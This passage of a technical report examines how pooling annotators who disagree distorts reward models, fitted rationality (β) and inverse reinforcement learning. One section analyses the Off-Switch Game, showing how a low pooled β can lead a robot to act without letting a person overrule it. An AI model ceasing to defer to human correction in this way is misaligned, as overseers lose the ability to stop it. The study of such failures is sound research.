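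Disagreement between people is harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues applied the normal version to their datasets, its estimates distinguished contested from agreed pairs 55% of the time in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2 (chance is 50%). It also predicted annotators' preferences poorly, with 53% and 57% accuracy. They then trained a variant that also used ties and the strength of each preference, and that allowed the rewards of two similar answers to be correlated. This variant distinguished contested from agreed pairs 62% and 58% of the time, and predicted preferences as accurately as a standard reward model. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% in HelpSteer2. Much of the information about disagreement therefore seems to be in ties, scores and strength of preference, which a Bradley–Terry model discards.

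### How much raters differ

A rater's habits can look like a difference in taste. Some people give most answers 80 out of 100 and others give most of them 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured this in PRISM, where participants from 75 countries scored the answers of language models from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters:

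score = slope × reward + offset + error.

The offset is how generous the rater is in general, and the slope is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of pooled reward. Few people gave enough scores to fit a reliable line, so Raj pulled each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there was least data. This lowered the typical error in predicting a rater's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%).

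Most of the gain came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets lowered the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes lowered it by 0.7%. An offset has no effect on a comparison, because a rater who adds 20 points to every score still prefers the same answers. The largest measured difference between raters would therefore never shrink a Bradley–Terry margin, though it does cause problems for engineers who pool scores.

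Slopes affect margins, but a small slope can have several causes. The rater may use a narrow part of the scale, care less about the qualities that the pooled reward tracks, or judge some of those qualities differently. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in values rather than rating noise. After the adjustment, only one rater had a negative slope, so hardly anyone's scores ran against the pooled reward overall. Raters could still be deeply divided over particular answers. The adjustment also makes negative slopes rarer, because it pulls slopes towards a positive average.

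Sorting raters into demographic groups wouldn't capture much of this either. Among the links between six characteristics and the fitted lines, only the one between gender and the offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The accuracy of predicted comparisons stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers.

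A direct test of shrinkage would require fitting a margin or a temperature to each annotator, averaging the results and comparing that average with a pooled fit to the same pairs. Raj doesn't make this comparison, and neither do Zhang and colleagues or Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their results show that annotators differ and that the pooling rule changes the margins, but they don't show how much smaller a pooled margin is than the individual annotators' margins.

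### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF labels often reflect no genuine preference, which challenges this report's assumption so far that annotators who disagree want different things. They draw on survey research beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different preference.

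If this is right, a small pooled margin may not be a mistake. The 70/30 group chooses A 65.2% of the time, and so does a group in which 40% of people have a margin of +2 and the other 60% answer at random. Giving everyone A would disappoint 30% of the first group but nobody in the second, since nobody there prefers B. Pooled labels can't distinguish the two groups, though asking the same people again might.

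Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for repeated questions and found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper puts more weight on its finding that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of such cases. Both figures can be true only if the annotators with many repeated exchanges were much more consistent than the rest. The reported average difference across all 683 cases, 23.7 points, is also hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15.

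They then sorted 44 inconsistencies on identical exchanges by cause, and classed 57% of these inconsistencies as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. The sorting relied on content, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. The data show that people's scores were unstable, but the reasons are largely the researchers' interpretation.

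A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators' ratings of three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Most ratings were fairly consistent. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

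Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation is informative, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a random utility model can represent. They also distinguish non-attitudes from differences in how annotators interpret the question, which repeating it would not reveal. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Their disagreement is stable but comes from the instructions, so the remedy is a clearer question rather than a reward model for each person.

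In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency makes the labels more permissive, but they leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

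Part of the link may come from the rating scale itself. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who sees degrees of harm uses more of the scale and varies more. Removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would then do the same to people who really do see less harm in these prompts, treating their disagreement as noise.

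## What changes when the data are demonstrations instead of comparisons?

A demonstration contains more information than a comparison because the person carries out a whole task, such as driving across town or guiding a robot arm past a laptop. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward from such behaviour. Fitting one reward to everyone's demonstrations still averages over people who want different things. But demonstrations also include choices that everyone agrees on, and if a single β is fitted to all the choices, disagreement about some of them can make people look careless in the rest.

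### A Boltzmann model of trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, and its return is the total reward along the way. Infinitely many reward functions could explain the same demonstrations, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, so IRL needs a further assumption. The most popular one comes from the maximum entropy IRL of Ziebart and colleagues (2008), who used it to model the routes that drivers take. With β written out, it is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole trajectories:

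P(trajectory) = exp(β × return) / Σ exp(β × return′),

where the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have taken. The original version has no separate β, which amounts to setting it at 1. Other versions apply the formula to each action. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a person choose an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return to expect after that action.

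*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the entropy term lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". If one reward is fitted to everyone's demonstrations, the algorithm also treats the actions of someone with a different goal as mistakes.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the modeller may be wrong about which trajectories the person was choosing from. For example, a driver who takes the long way round may not know about the shortcut.

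When the return is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of driving or number of turns, the best-fitting weights make the model's average feature totals equal the demonstrators' averages. This implies that if there is one true reward and the demonstrators fall short of maximizing it in various ways, a policy fitted to all of them earns exactly their average reward, as Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*.

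### A fork in the road

Suppose that 70% of drivers prefer the left road at a fork and 30% prefer the right, and that each driver's preferred road has a return 6 higher than the other's. Every driver has a β of 1, so each takes their preferred road 99.8% of the time. An engineer fixes the reward to match the majority's, in which the left road is better by 6, and estimates only β.

Overall, 69.9% of the trips go left, a log-odds of 0.84. The fitted β solves 6β = 0.84, so it is 0.14. If every driver's margin were 2, as in the earlier 70/30 group, the fitted β would be 0.31.

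| Each driver's margin | Trips that go left | Log-odds | Fitted β | True β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 65.2% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 6 | 69.9% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 20 | 70.0% | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1 |

The stronger the drivers' preferences are, the less rational the drivers look. The log-odds stay below the same ceiling of 0.85 as before, but the engineer divides them by a growing margin, so the fitted β falls. Under the majority's reward, each driver who turns right loses 6 units of return instead of 2, and only a very low β can explain why so many drivers would do that.

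Large margins are common in demonstrations because returns add up along the way. If each block on the preferred road is worth an extra 0.5, the margin is 2 after four blocks and 6 after twelve. A β fitted at one fork therefore mispredicts choices at another, just as a pooled λ fitted to one game mispredicts choices in another. The β from the four-block fork predicts that 87% of drivers will go left at the twelve-block fork, but only 70% do. The β from the twelve-block fork predicts 57% at the four-block fork, where 65% go left.

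The fitted β also depends on trajectories that hardly anyone takes. Suppose there are also 100 ways of driving through a hedge, each with a return 10 below that of the driver's preferred road. At a β of 0.14, the model would predict that most drivers leave the road, so the best-fitting β rises to 0.61. This is closer to the true value, but the model now predicts that only 2% of drivers take the right-hand road, when 30% do, and that 17% go through the hedge, when fewer than 1% do. A fairly high β therefore doesn't show that the demonstrators agree.

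### When the misfit goes into the reward weights

The engineer could instead fix β at 1 and estimate the margin between the roads, which would come out at 0.84. This changes only the description of the people when there is a single margin, as with the ten annotators earlier, but it also changes the predictions when there is more than one feature. For example, the fork without the hedges could have a pothole further on, where the roads have joined again. Everyone values avoiding it at 3, so 95% of drivers steer around it.

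| What the engineer fixes | β | Weight on route | Weight on pothole | Predicted to go left | Predicted to avoid the pothole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, at the majority's | 0.27 | 6 | 3 | 83% | 69% |
| β, at 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Length of the weight vector, at 1 | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 70% | 95% |

When the reward is fixed, only β can adjust to account for the misfit. Its fitted value is a compromise that is wrong for both the route and the potholes, and the drivers' disagreement about the route makes them look careless about potholes. When the weights can be fitted, the weight the drivers disagree on shrinks, and the weight they share is estimated correctly.

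Fixing the length of the weight vector spreads the error over both β and the weights. On this scale, a majority driver has a β of 6.71 and weights of 0.89 on the route and 0.45 on the pothole. The pooled β is less than half that. The pooled weights imply that drivers care over three times as much about the pothole as about the route, but each driver cares half as much about the pothole as about the route.

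The weights can reflect only differences that the features describe. If the two roads have identical features, the model gives each of them half of the trips, whatever the weights and β, so the disagreement affects neither. A poor choice of features can also make the model predict something that nobody did. Suppose half of a group walks around the left side of a table and half around the right, and the only feature is sideways position, at −1 for left, 0 for the middle and +1 for right. The average position is 0. A weight of zero reproduces that average by making all three paths equally likely, so the model predicts that people will walk straight into the table a third of the time. Adding a feature for collisions would fix this.

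### A low β as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues treat a low fitted β as a sign that the person cares about something missing from the robot's reward model (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). Their robot estimates β along with the feature weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot can stop and ask, or disregard what it can't explain. They fix the scale by keeping the weight vector at length 1.

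In Bobu and colleagues' main experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the sum over all trajectories with a sample of 1,500.

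The researchers first asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, a preference the robot's model could represent. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β with the correct weights. In the one they show in detail, β peaked at around 100, the top of the range. When they pooled all 12, the weights were still correct but β peaked at around 1, which they attribute to two demonstrations that came too close to the laptop. This fall shows that a few people who act differently can lower the β of a whole group, but its size means little because a single near-perfect demonstration always favours the highest β available.

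They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model could not represent. The estimates spread over all the weights, with most of the probability at the lowest values of β. Pooling the demonstrations strengthened this result.

Two further tests gave less clear results. In one, which began from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and these gave a high β for the wrong goal. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The best path under the model's formula drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all 12 together pointed to the correct weights.

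Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it is moving. Here β is high when the push achieves its effect with little wasted effort. Twelve other people tried a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. When the robot's model lacked the feature that people were correcting, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target. When the model had the feature, the two robots did equally well.

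### Missing feature or mixed group?

These experiments don't test whether β can detect disagreement, because everyone had the same instructions. In the study of corrections, Bobu and colleagues showed each participant the trajectory to teach, since people might otherwise have preferred different ways of doing the task.

A missing feature can produce the same β as a mixed group. Suppose all drivers agree that the left road is better by 6 on the features in the model, but the right road has a view, which the model omits, worth 5.16 to each of them. The true margin is then 0.84, so each driver goes left 70% of the time, and the fitted β is 0.14. If the trips are anonymous, they look the same as those of the 70/30 group. The engineer should add the view to the model if it is the cause, but no feature of the road would help with the mixed group, because its drivers differ from one another.

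Fitting a separate model to each person can sometimes distinguish different goals from a missing feature. If people have different goals that the model can represent, each person's demonstrations should give a high β with different weights, and only the pooled β should be low. If a feature is missing for everyone, β should be low for individuals too, as it was when people kept the cup away from their bodies. This works only if each person's demonstrations are detailed enough, because a single left turn fits some reward perfectly, whatever the driver's goal was.

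Neither pattern is conclusive. The laptop demonstrations gave a high β when fitted individually and a lower one when fitted together, although everyone had the same instructions. In the test with the different starting position, people with a single goal produced two clusters of paths, one of which looked like evidence of another goal.

A low β can also mean that the Boltzmann model itself is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. Cundy and Filan give the example of a taxi driver who reaches a destination by first driving to a familiar workplace nearby. The detour is a planning habit, but it could be mistaken in an ordinary fit for noise or a liking for that street. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that treating a systematic bias as noise can give a worse estimate of the reward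 than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Drivers who always turn right also depart systematically from the majority's reward, though they aren't biased.

A robot that disregards input with a low β may therefore avoid learning from clumsy gestures, but in a mixed group it may also ignore people who know exactly what they want.

### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Another approach is to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one best policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and that everyone follows it imperfectly. If P*(a) is the probability that the best policy takes action a, a person with expertise ρ takes it with probability

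P(a) = ρ P*(a) + (1 − ρ)/n,

where n is the number of possible actions. An expert with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and someone with ρ = 0 acts completely at random. The method estimates the policy and everyone's expertise together, using only the actions and a record of who took them. It doesn't estimate a reward.

This works well when people share a goal. In a simulated game with moving obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, the learned policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary imitation. On a task in which six people used a robot arm to put a nut on a rod, the success rate averaged 66% over seven selections of the data, compared with 62% for the best existing method. With all six people's data, the two methods tied at 78%. Chess is a favourable case because nearly all players are trying to win. When Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five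 groups by rating, the estimated expertise rose from 0.921 in the lowest group to 0.933 in the highest.

At the fork, the same method would underestimate the minority's skill. The best-fitting policy is to go left, which gives the majority drivers an expertise close to 1. The minority almost always go right, but even an expertise of zero, the lowest possible, predicts that they go left half the time. The method would therefore give a skilled driver with a different destination the same expertise as someone who tosses a coin. If each driver has a single expertise level for the whole trip, the method would also disregard how well the minority steer around the pothole.

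The quality of the fit would not reveal the problem, because the typical probability that the model assigns to a driver's actual choice rises from 54% with ordinary imitation to 80% with estimated expertise. A separate policy for each driver would raise it to 98%.

The method doesn't always rate the majority as the experts. If their margin were only 1, they would go left 73% of the time, while the minority still went right almost every time. The best-fitting policy would then be to go right, and the method would rate the majority as incompetent. Its estimate of expertise depends on how many demonstrations a group provides and how consistent they are, neither of which shows that the group's goal is right.

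Beliaev and colleagues also let expertise vary from one situation to another. In a test with three consecutive tasks, each of three demonstrators was expert at a different task and acted almost randomly in the others. The learned policy scored 0.70, well above the best demonstrator's 0.44. At the fork, this version could give a minority driver a very low expertise score for choosing roads and a high one for avoiding potholes. That contrast might lead an engineer to ask where the driver was going.

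Beliaev and Pedarsani give each demonstrator a personal β and a personal deviation from the shared reward, so their model can represent a driver who prefers the right-hand road. But they call the deviation a lack of accuracy. They also penalise large deviations, because the data don't determine how to divide a person's reward into a shared part and a deviation. If β is 1 for everyone and the penalty is light and quadratic, the shared margin at the fork is the average of the drivers' margins, 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. No driver has this margin, but the method would treat it as the true one.

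In the simulated grid worlds, the deviations were random errors around a known reward. The method improved performance by 30% on average over ordinary maximum entropy IRL, but this doesn't show that it would handle real differences in goals.

People with the same goal can behave differently, and some methods build on this. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) looks for a shared task reward behind people's different strategies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) assumes that experts share a reward but differ in how much they discount the future. Under that assumption, the drivers who turn right might want the same things as the others but be less patient. These methods can find a common goal that a pooled fit would miss, but they assume that one exists.

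Dropping the Boltzmann model doesn't remove that assumption. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the analyst set a limit in advance on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible return, then keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. If the analyst declares both groups at the fork to be perfect drivers, the only rewards left are those that assign the two roads equal value. The groups' opposite preferences of 6 cancel to zero, this time without any noise in the model. To keep the majority's reward, the analyst would have to declare the minority to be bad drivers.

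## When does the error do harm, and when is it harmless?

A margin that is too small does harm only when someone uses its size. Picking the best of several answers uses only their order, so if an engineer samples 16 answers, scores them and shows the user the top one, dividing every reward by three doesn't change which answer the user sees. Predictions of how many people will choose each option can also stay accurate when margins are too small, as in Cramer's simulations.

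The ranking of responses can change when the margins of contested pairs shrink more than others, and for some groups the pooled margin has the wrong sign. These errors affect every use of a reward model, but the uses below are also sensitive to uniform shrinkage.

### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually depends on the size of the margins. In the standard method, which Liu and colleagues set out, the engineer maximises the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/η) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two answers,

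log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + margin/η.

Suppose both answers start out equally likely and η is 0.5. If everyone has a margin of 2, the log-odds are 4 and the trained model gives A 98% of the time. The 70/30 group, in which everyone has a margin of +2 or −2, has a pooled margin of only 0.63, which gives log-odds of 1.26, or 78%. The engineer would get the same 78% in the first case by raising η to about 1.6.

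Most of that drop isn't an error if the engineer wants to maximise average reward. Using the group's true mean margin of 0.8 would give 83%, rather than 78%. Attenuation therefore accounts for about 5 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 15 or so reflect the 30% of people who want B. DPO also produces 78%, because its loss comes from the same formula.

Only the ratio of margin to η matters, so an engineer can undo uniform shrinkage by lowering η to about 0.16. Someone who tunes η by looking at the model's answers may do this without knowing that the margins have shrunk. But if margins have shrunk only on contested questions, the lower η also applies to all the others, where it weakens the penalty that guards against possible errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 0.3, training raises that answer's share from 50% to 65% when η is 0.5, but to 87% when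 η is 0.16.

Some training methods remove the scale of the rewards. In its original form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A margin of 0.63 then has the same effect as a margin of 2. This cancels the shrinkage, but it also trains the model as strongly on a question that divides people as on one where they agree.

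### Costs, thresholds and further questions

The size of a reward also matters when a system weighs it against something with a fixed value. Suppose half of people value a web search before an answer at +1 and half at +3, and each search carries a penalty of 1.8 in the same units. The mean value is 2, so the search is worthwhile on average. But the pooled margin is 1.67, so a system that relied on it would skip the search.

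The pooled fit can also affect which comparisons an engineer collects next. Liu and colleagues describe a method that picks the comparisons that should reveal most about the reward weights. For a given difference in features, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins. This is 0.10 for a pair on which everyone has a margin of 2, and 0.23 for a pair that splits people 70/30. The method would rate the contested pair more than twice as informative and spend more of the budget on it, although extra anonymous labels would only measure the split more precisely.

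### When reliability weights silence a minority

A common response to noisy labels is to give each annotator a separate β. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, annotator j prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(βⱼ [r(A) − r(B)]),

where r is one reward function shared by everyone. They interpret a larger β as greater reliability or expertise. But the formula measures how well a person's choices follow the shared reward, which also depends on whether the person shares it.

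Suppose that r is the majority's reward and that a careful member of the majority has a β of 1. An equally careful annotator with the opposite taste chooses A with probability σ(−margin), so their fitted β is −1. If the model doesn't allow a negative β, the best fit is 0.

| Annotator | Fitted β | Effect of the labels on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the majority's taste, careful | 1 | Count in full |
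| Shares it, but makes more mistakes | Between 0 and 1 | Count for less |
| Answers at random | About 0 | Almost none |
| Judges by an unrelated criterion | About 0 | Almost none |
| Opposite taste, negative β not allowed | 0 | None |
| Opposite taste, negative β allowed | −1 | Count in reverse |

The last column follows from the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the shared margin d. If the label y is 1 for A and 0 for B, each label from annotator j adds βⱼ[y − σ(βⱼd)] to that slope. When βⱼ is 0, the label adds nothing. When βⱼ is −1 and the annotator picks B, the label adds σ(−d), which is positive, so the vote for B counts as evidence for A.

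In the 70/30 group, a fit that doesn't allow negative β gives the minority a β of 0 and returns the majority's margin of 2. With η at 0.5, the trained model again gives A 98% of the time. The margin is no longer too small, but only because the fit has excluded 30% of the people. The group's mean margin is still 0.8.

An annotator can lose influence even on questions where everyone agrees. Suppose the majority values accuracy and bluntness equally, while one annotator values accuracy just as much but dislikes bluntness as strongly as the others like it. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, this annotator's best-fitting β is exactly 0, so even their views on accuracy don't affect the fit.

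The earlier method for estimating demonstrators' expertise treated skilled drivers who had a different destination the same way. Here the weights can also determine whom the engineer asks. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the question and the annotator together. Under the formula above, the information in a label is proportional to βⱼ², so labels from an annotator with an estimated β of 0 appear to carry no information. The system then stops asking that person and never collects the answers that could correct the estimate.

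Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much choosing the right annotator helps. They simulated four teachers who compared short clips of a robot's movements, each with a high β for some kinds of clip and a low β for others. Each comparison went either to a random teacher or to the one with the highest β for it. Over five runs, the average final score on a walking task was 259 with random teachers and 890 with the best ones. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, with large differences between runs.

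These gains are an upper limit, because the learner had direct access to each teacher's β, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't possible with real people. All four teachers also had the same true reward. The paper defines expertise as how reliably people judge according to their own preferences, but its formula contains only the shared reward. If real teachers wanted different things, an estimate of expertise based on that formula would partly measure how closely each teacher's preferences matched the shared reward.

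Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per annotator is restrictive, since someone may be reliable on some prompts and not on others. They describe newer models in which β depends on the type of context, or on the annotator's background and demographic characteristics. Letting β vary by context could preserve the dissenting annotator's labels on accuracy. Letting it depend on demographics could do more harm, because a group with a shared but unusual taste would get a low β, and a new member would have little influence even before labeling anything.

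### When a system stops deferring

A fitted β can also affect whether a system lets people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain about U.

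A perfectly rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative, so waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if U could be positive or negative. But if the robot is certain of U, it should wait only for someone who never makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a person who errs according to the logit formula. (Their β is a temperature, so a high value there corresponds to a low β here.) If the robot's estimate of U has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

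s² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how steeply the chance of permission rises with U. A correction is a decision by the person against the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty about U favours waiting. If a person chooses almost at random, the slope is close to zero and the second term dominates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

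Pooling can make a competent adult look a little like the toddler. Suppose a robot estimates an 80% chance that an action is worth +1 to Ana, the annotator who picked the blunt answer 95 times out of 100, and a 20% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If Ana decides correctly with probability p, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), or p − 0.2. The robot should therefore wait if p is above 80%.

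Ana's own β of 2.94 gives p = 95%, so waiting is worth 0.75 and the robot should wait. The β fitted to all ten annotators is only 0.75, because three of them disagree with Ana. That gives p = 68%, so waiting appears to be worth only 0.48 and the robot acts without asking her. Recording the misfit as a smaller reward instead of a lower β would lead to the same decision.

The source of the robot's confidence matters too. If its 80% came from other evidence, the low β tips the decision against Ana. If all its confidence came from Ana's earlier answers, interpreted with the same low β, the two errors would cancel. Starting from even odds, the robot would stop waiting once she had favoured the action at least two more times than she had opposed it, whatever β it used.

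The pooled figure is correct if the robot serves the majority's interests and one of the ten annotators, drawn at random, holds the switch, because that person will make the majority's choice 68% of the time. In that case, acting without asking follows from the decision to serve only the majority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave both the effects of a wrong model and games with a second person to future work.

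A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), restates the trade-off and stresses that an overly uncertain robot waits so often that it becomes inefficient. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the 2017 paper models an irrational person as one who minimises their own utility, which they find counterintuitive. It is a strange model of error, but it describes a careful dissenter fairly well if the robot measures that person's choices against the majority's reward.

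In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the robot first learns the person's utility from comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept a single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution over utilities sometimes did, even when they computed it only approximately. An ordinary reward model also gives a single estimate, so in this framework any finite β is enough to remove the reason to defer. The damage from a pooled β is therefore an extra problem for systems that represent their uncertainty.

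### Is a low β the safer mistake?

There is a good argument for erring towards a low β. If β is too high, it overstates how careful people are, and their mistakes count as strong evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated 10-by-10 grids with tiles in four colours. Each colour had a reward, and the four rewards formed a vector of length 1, which fixed the scale.

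The researchers estimated β from simulated people pursuing four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. They compared the fitted β with the true value and with a default of 1. Their main measure was regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to the best behaviour and 1 if the result is no better than random.

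When people's true β was well below 1, the default of 1 led to much higher regret than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. When the true β was above 1, the default was too low, but regret hardly changed. The inferred rewards became less accurate but still led to similar behaviour. Setting β too low is therefore safer for uses that need only good choices than for uses that need correct reward magnitudes.

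Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the likelihood. If a person makes a mistake that loses one unit of reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β). In a choice between two options, the true reward gives that mistake a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so one mistake can almost rule out the true reward. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best fit at any β. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If A is better by 0.1 and β is 1, the true reward gives the choice of A a probability of 52%, while a reward with a margin of 1 gives it 73% and so fits better. The simulations support a low β more strongly than this proof does.

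Fitting β also helps with some systematic errors. When simulated people both neglected the future and focused on extreme moments, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help with excessive optimism. In a study of seven people pursuing rewards assigned by the researchers, a fitted β beat the default for demonstrations given through a deliberately difficult interface (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34).

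Setting β low is less safe when the system chooses what to ask, because underestimating a reliable source can lead it to consult a worse one. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, so a default of 1 was too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations. Using the right values was particularly important there when choosing the type of feedback.

None of these tests involves disagreement, because each simulated or real person pursued one reward and the researchers measured regret against that reward. The 70/30 group shows how far the argument applies when people disagree. Suppose a learner assumes that either A or B is better by 2 for everyone. Each anonymous label multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by exp(2), or 7.4, if β is 1, and by 1.9 if β is the pooled 0.31. If the first three labels are one for A and two for B, a learner using a β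 of 1 is 88% sure of the wrong answer about the majority, while one using 0.31 is only 65% sure. So the low β is both safer and correct for learning what the majority wants from a few strangers' labels.

A low β gives little protection against the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose A is worth +1 to the majority and −1 to the minority, B is worth the reverse, and a compromise C is worth 0.5 to everybody. On average A is worth 0.4, so C is the best choice. A learner with the same two hypotheses will leave C for A once it is more than 75% sure that A is better. That takes a lead of one label for A with β at 1, and a lead of two with the pooled β. After 1,000 labels, A will typically lead by about 300, and both learners will be virtually certain that A is better, since neither hypothesis allows for two groups.

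### Lowering β on purpose

A more selective approach lowers β only for labels that are likely to be wrong. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for cognitive biases. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that a given choice reflects such a bias, and the label gets

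β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ sets the point at which the model starts to discount labels heavily and k sets how sharply it does so.

The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers paired each correct answer with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a language model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on test questions from 42.4% to 67.6%. When β was instead fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, accuracy was about 1.7%.

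A uniformly low β therefore gave no protection, probably because the reward model offset it with larger rewards. Training can also magnify a split. Here, a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answers, but the trained model gave those answers less than 2% of the time.

Varying β works because it changes which labels outweigh the others. When the margin is zero, each label pulls it with a force of β/2, so one correct label outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large. The improvement depends on how well the language model acting as judge recognises the bias. Biases it recognised more than 85% of the time improved by over 80 percentage points, while those it recognised less than 55% of the time improved by at most one point.

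Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's choices risks paternalism, but defend doing so by citing decades of experiments on these biases. The Linda problem also has a correct answer, while a choice between a blunt reply and a hedged one doesn't. Labels that split three to one look the same whether three quarters of people showed a bias or simply prefer blunt replies. If the judge treated a preference for blunt replies as a bias, the 30% who prefer hedged ones would outweigh the other 70% once their labels got more than 2.3 times the β.

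## How can disagreement be told from noise?

Researchers can tell whether people disagree or choose erratically when the same person answers more than once. One label from each person isn't enough, unless each person chooses among three options instead of two and stronger assumptions hold.

### Asking the same question twice

In the 70/30 group, people have a margin of +2 or −2 and choose A 65.2% of the time overall. A group in which everyone has a margin of 0.63 chooses A at the same rate. The earlier group, in which 40% have a margin of +2 and the other 60% have no preference and answer at random, does too. If each person gives one label, all three groups produce the same data, however many people answer.

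Now suppose that everyone answers the same question again later. In the uniform group, one person's two answers match with probability

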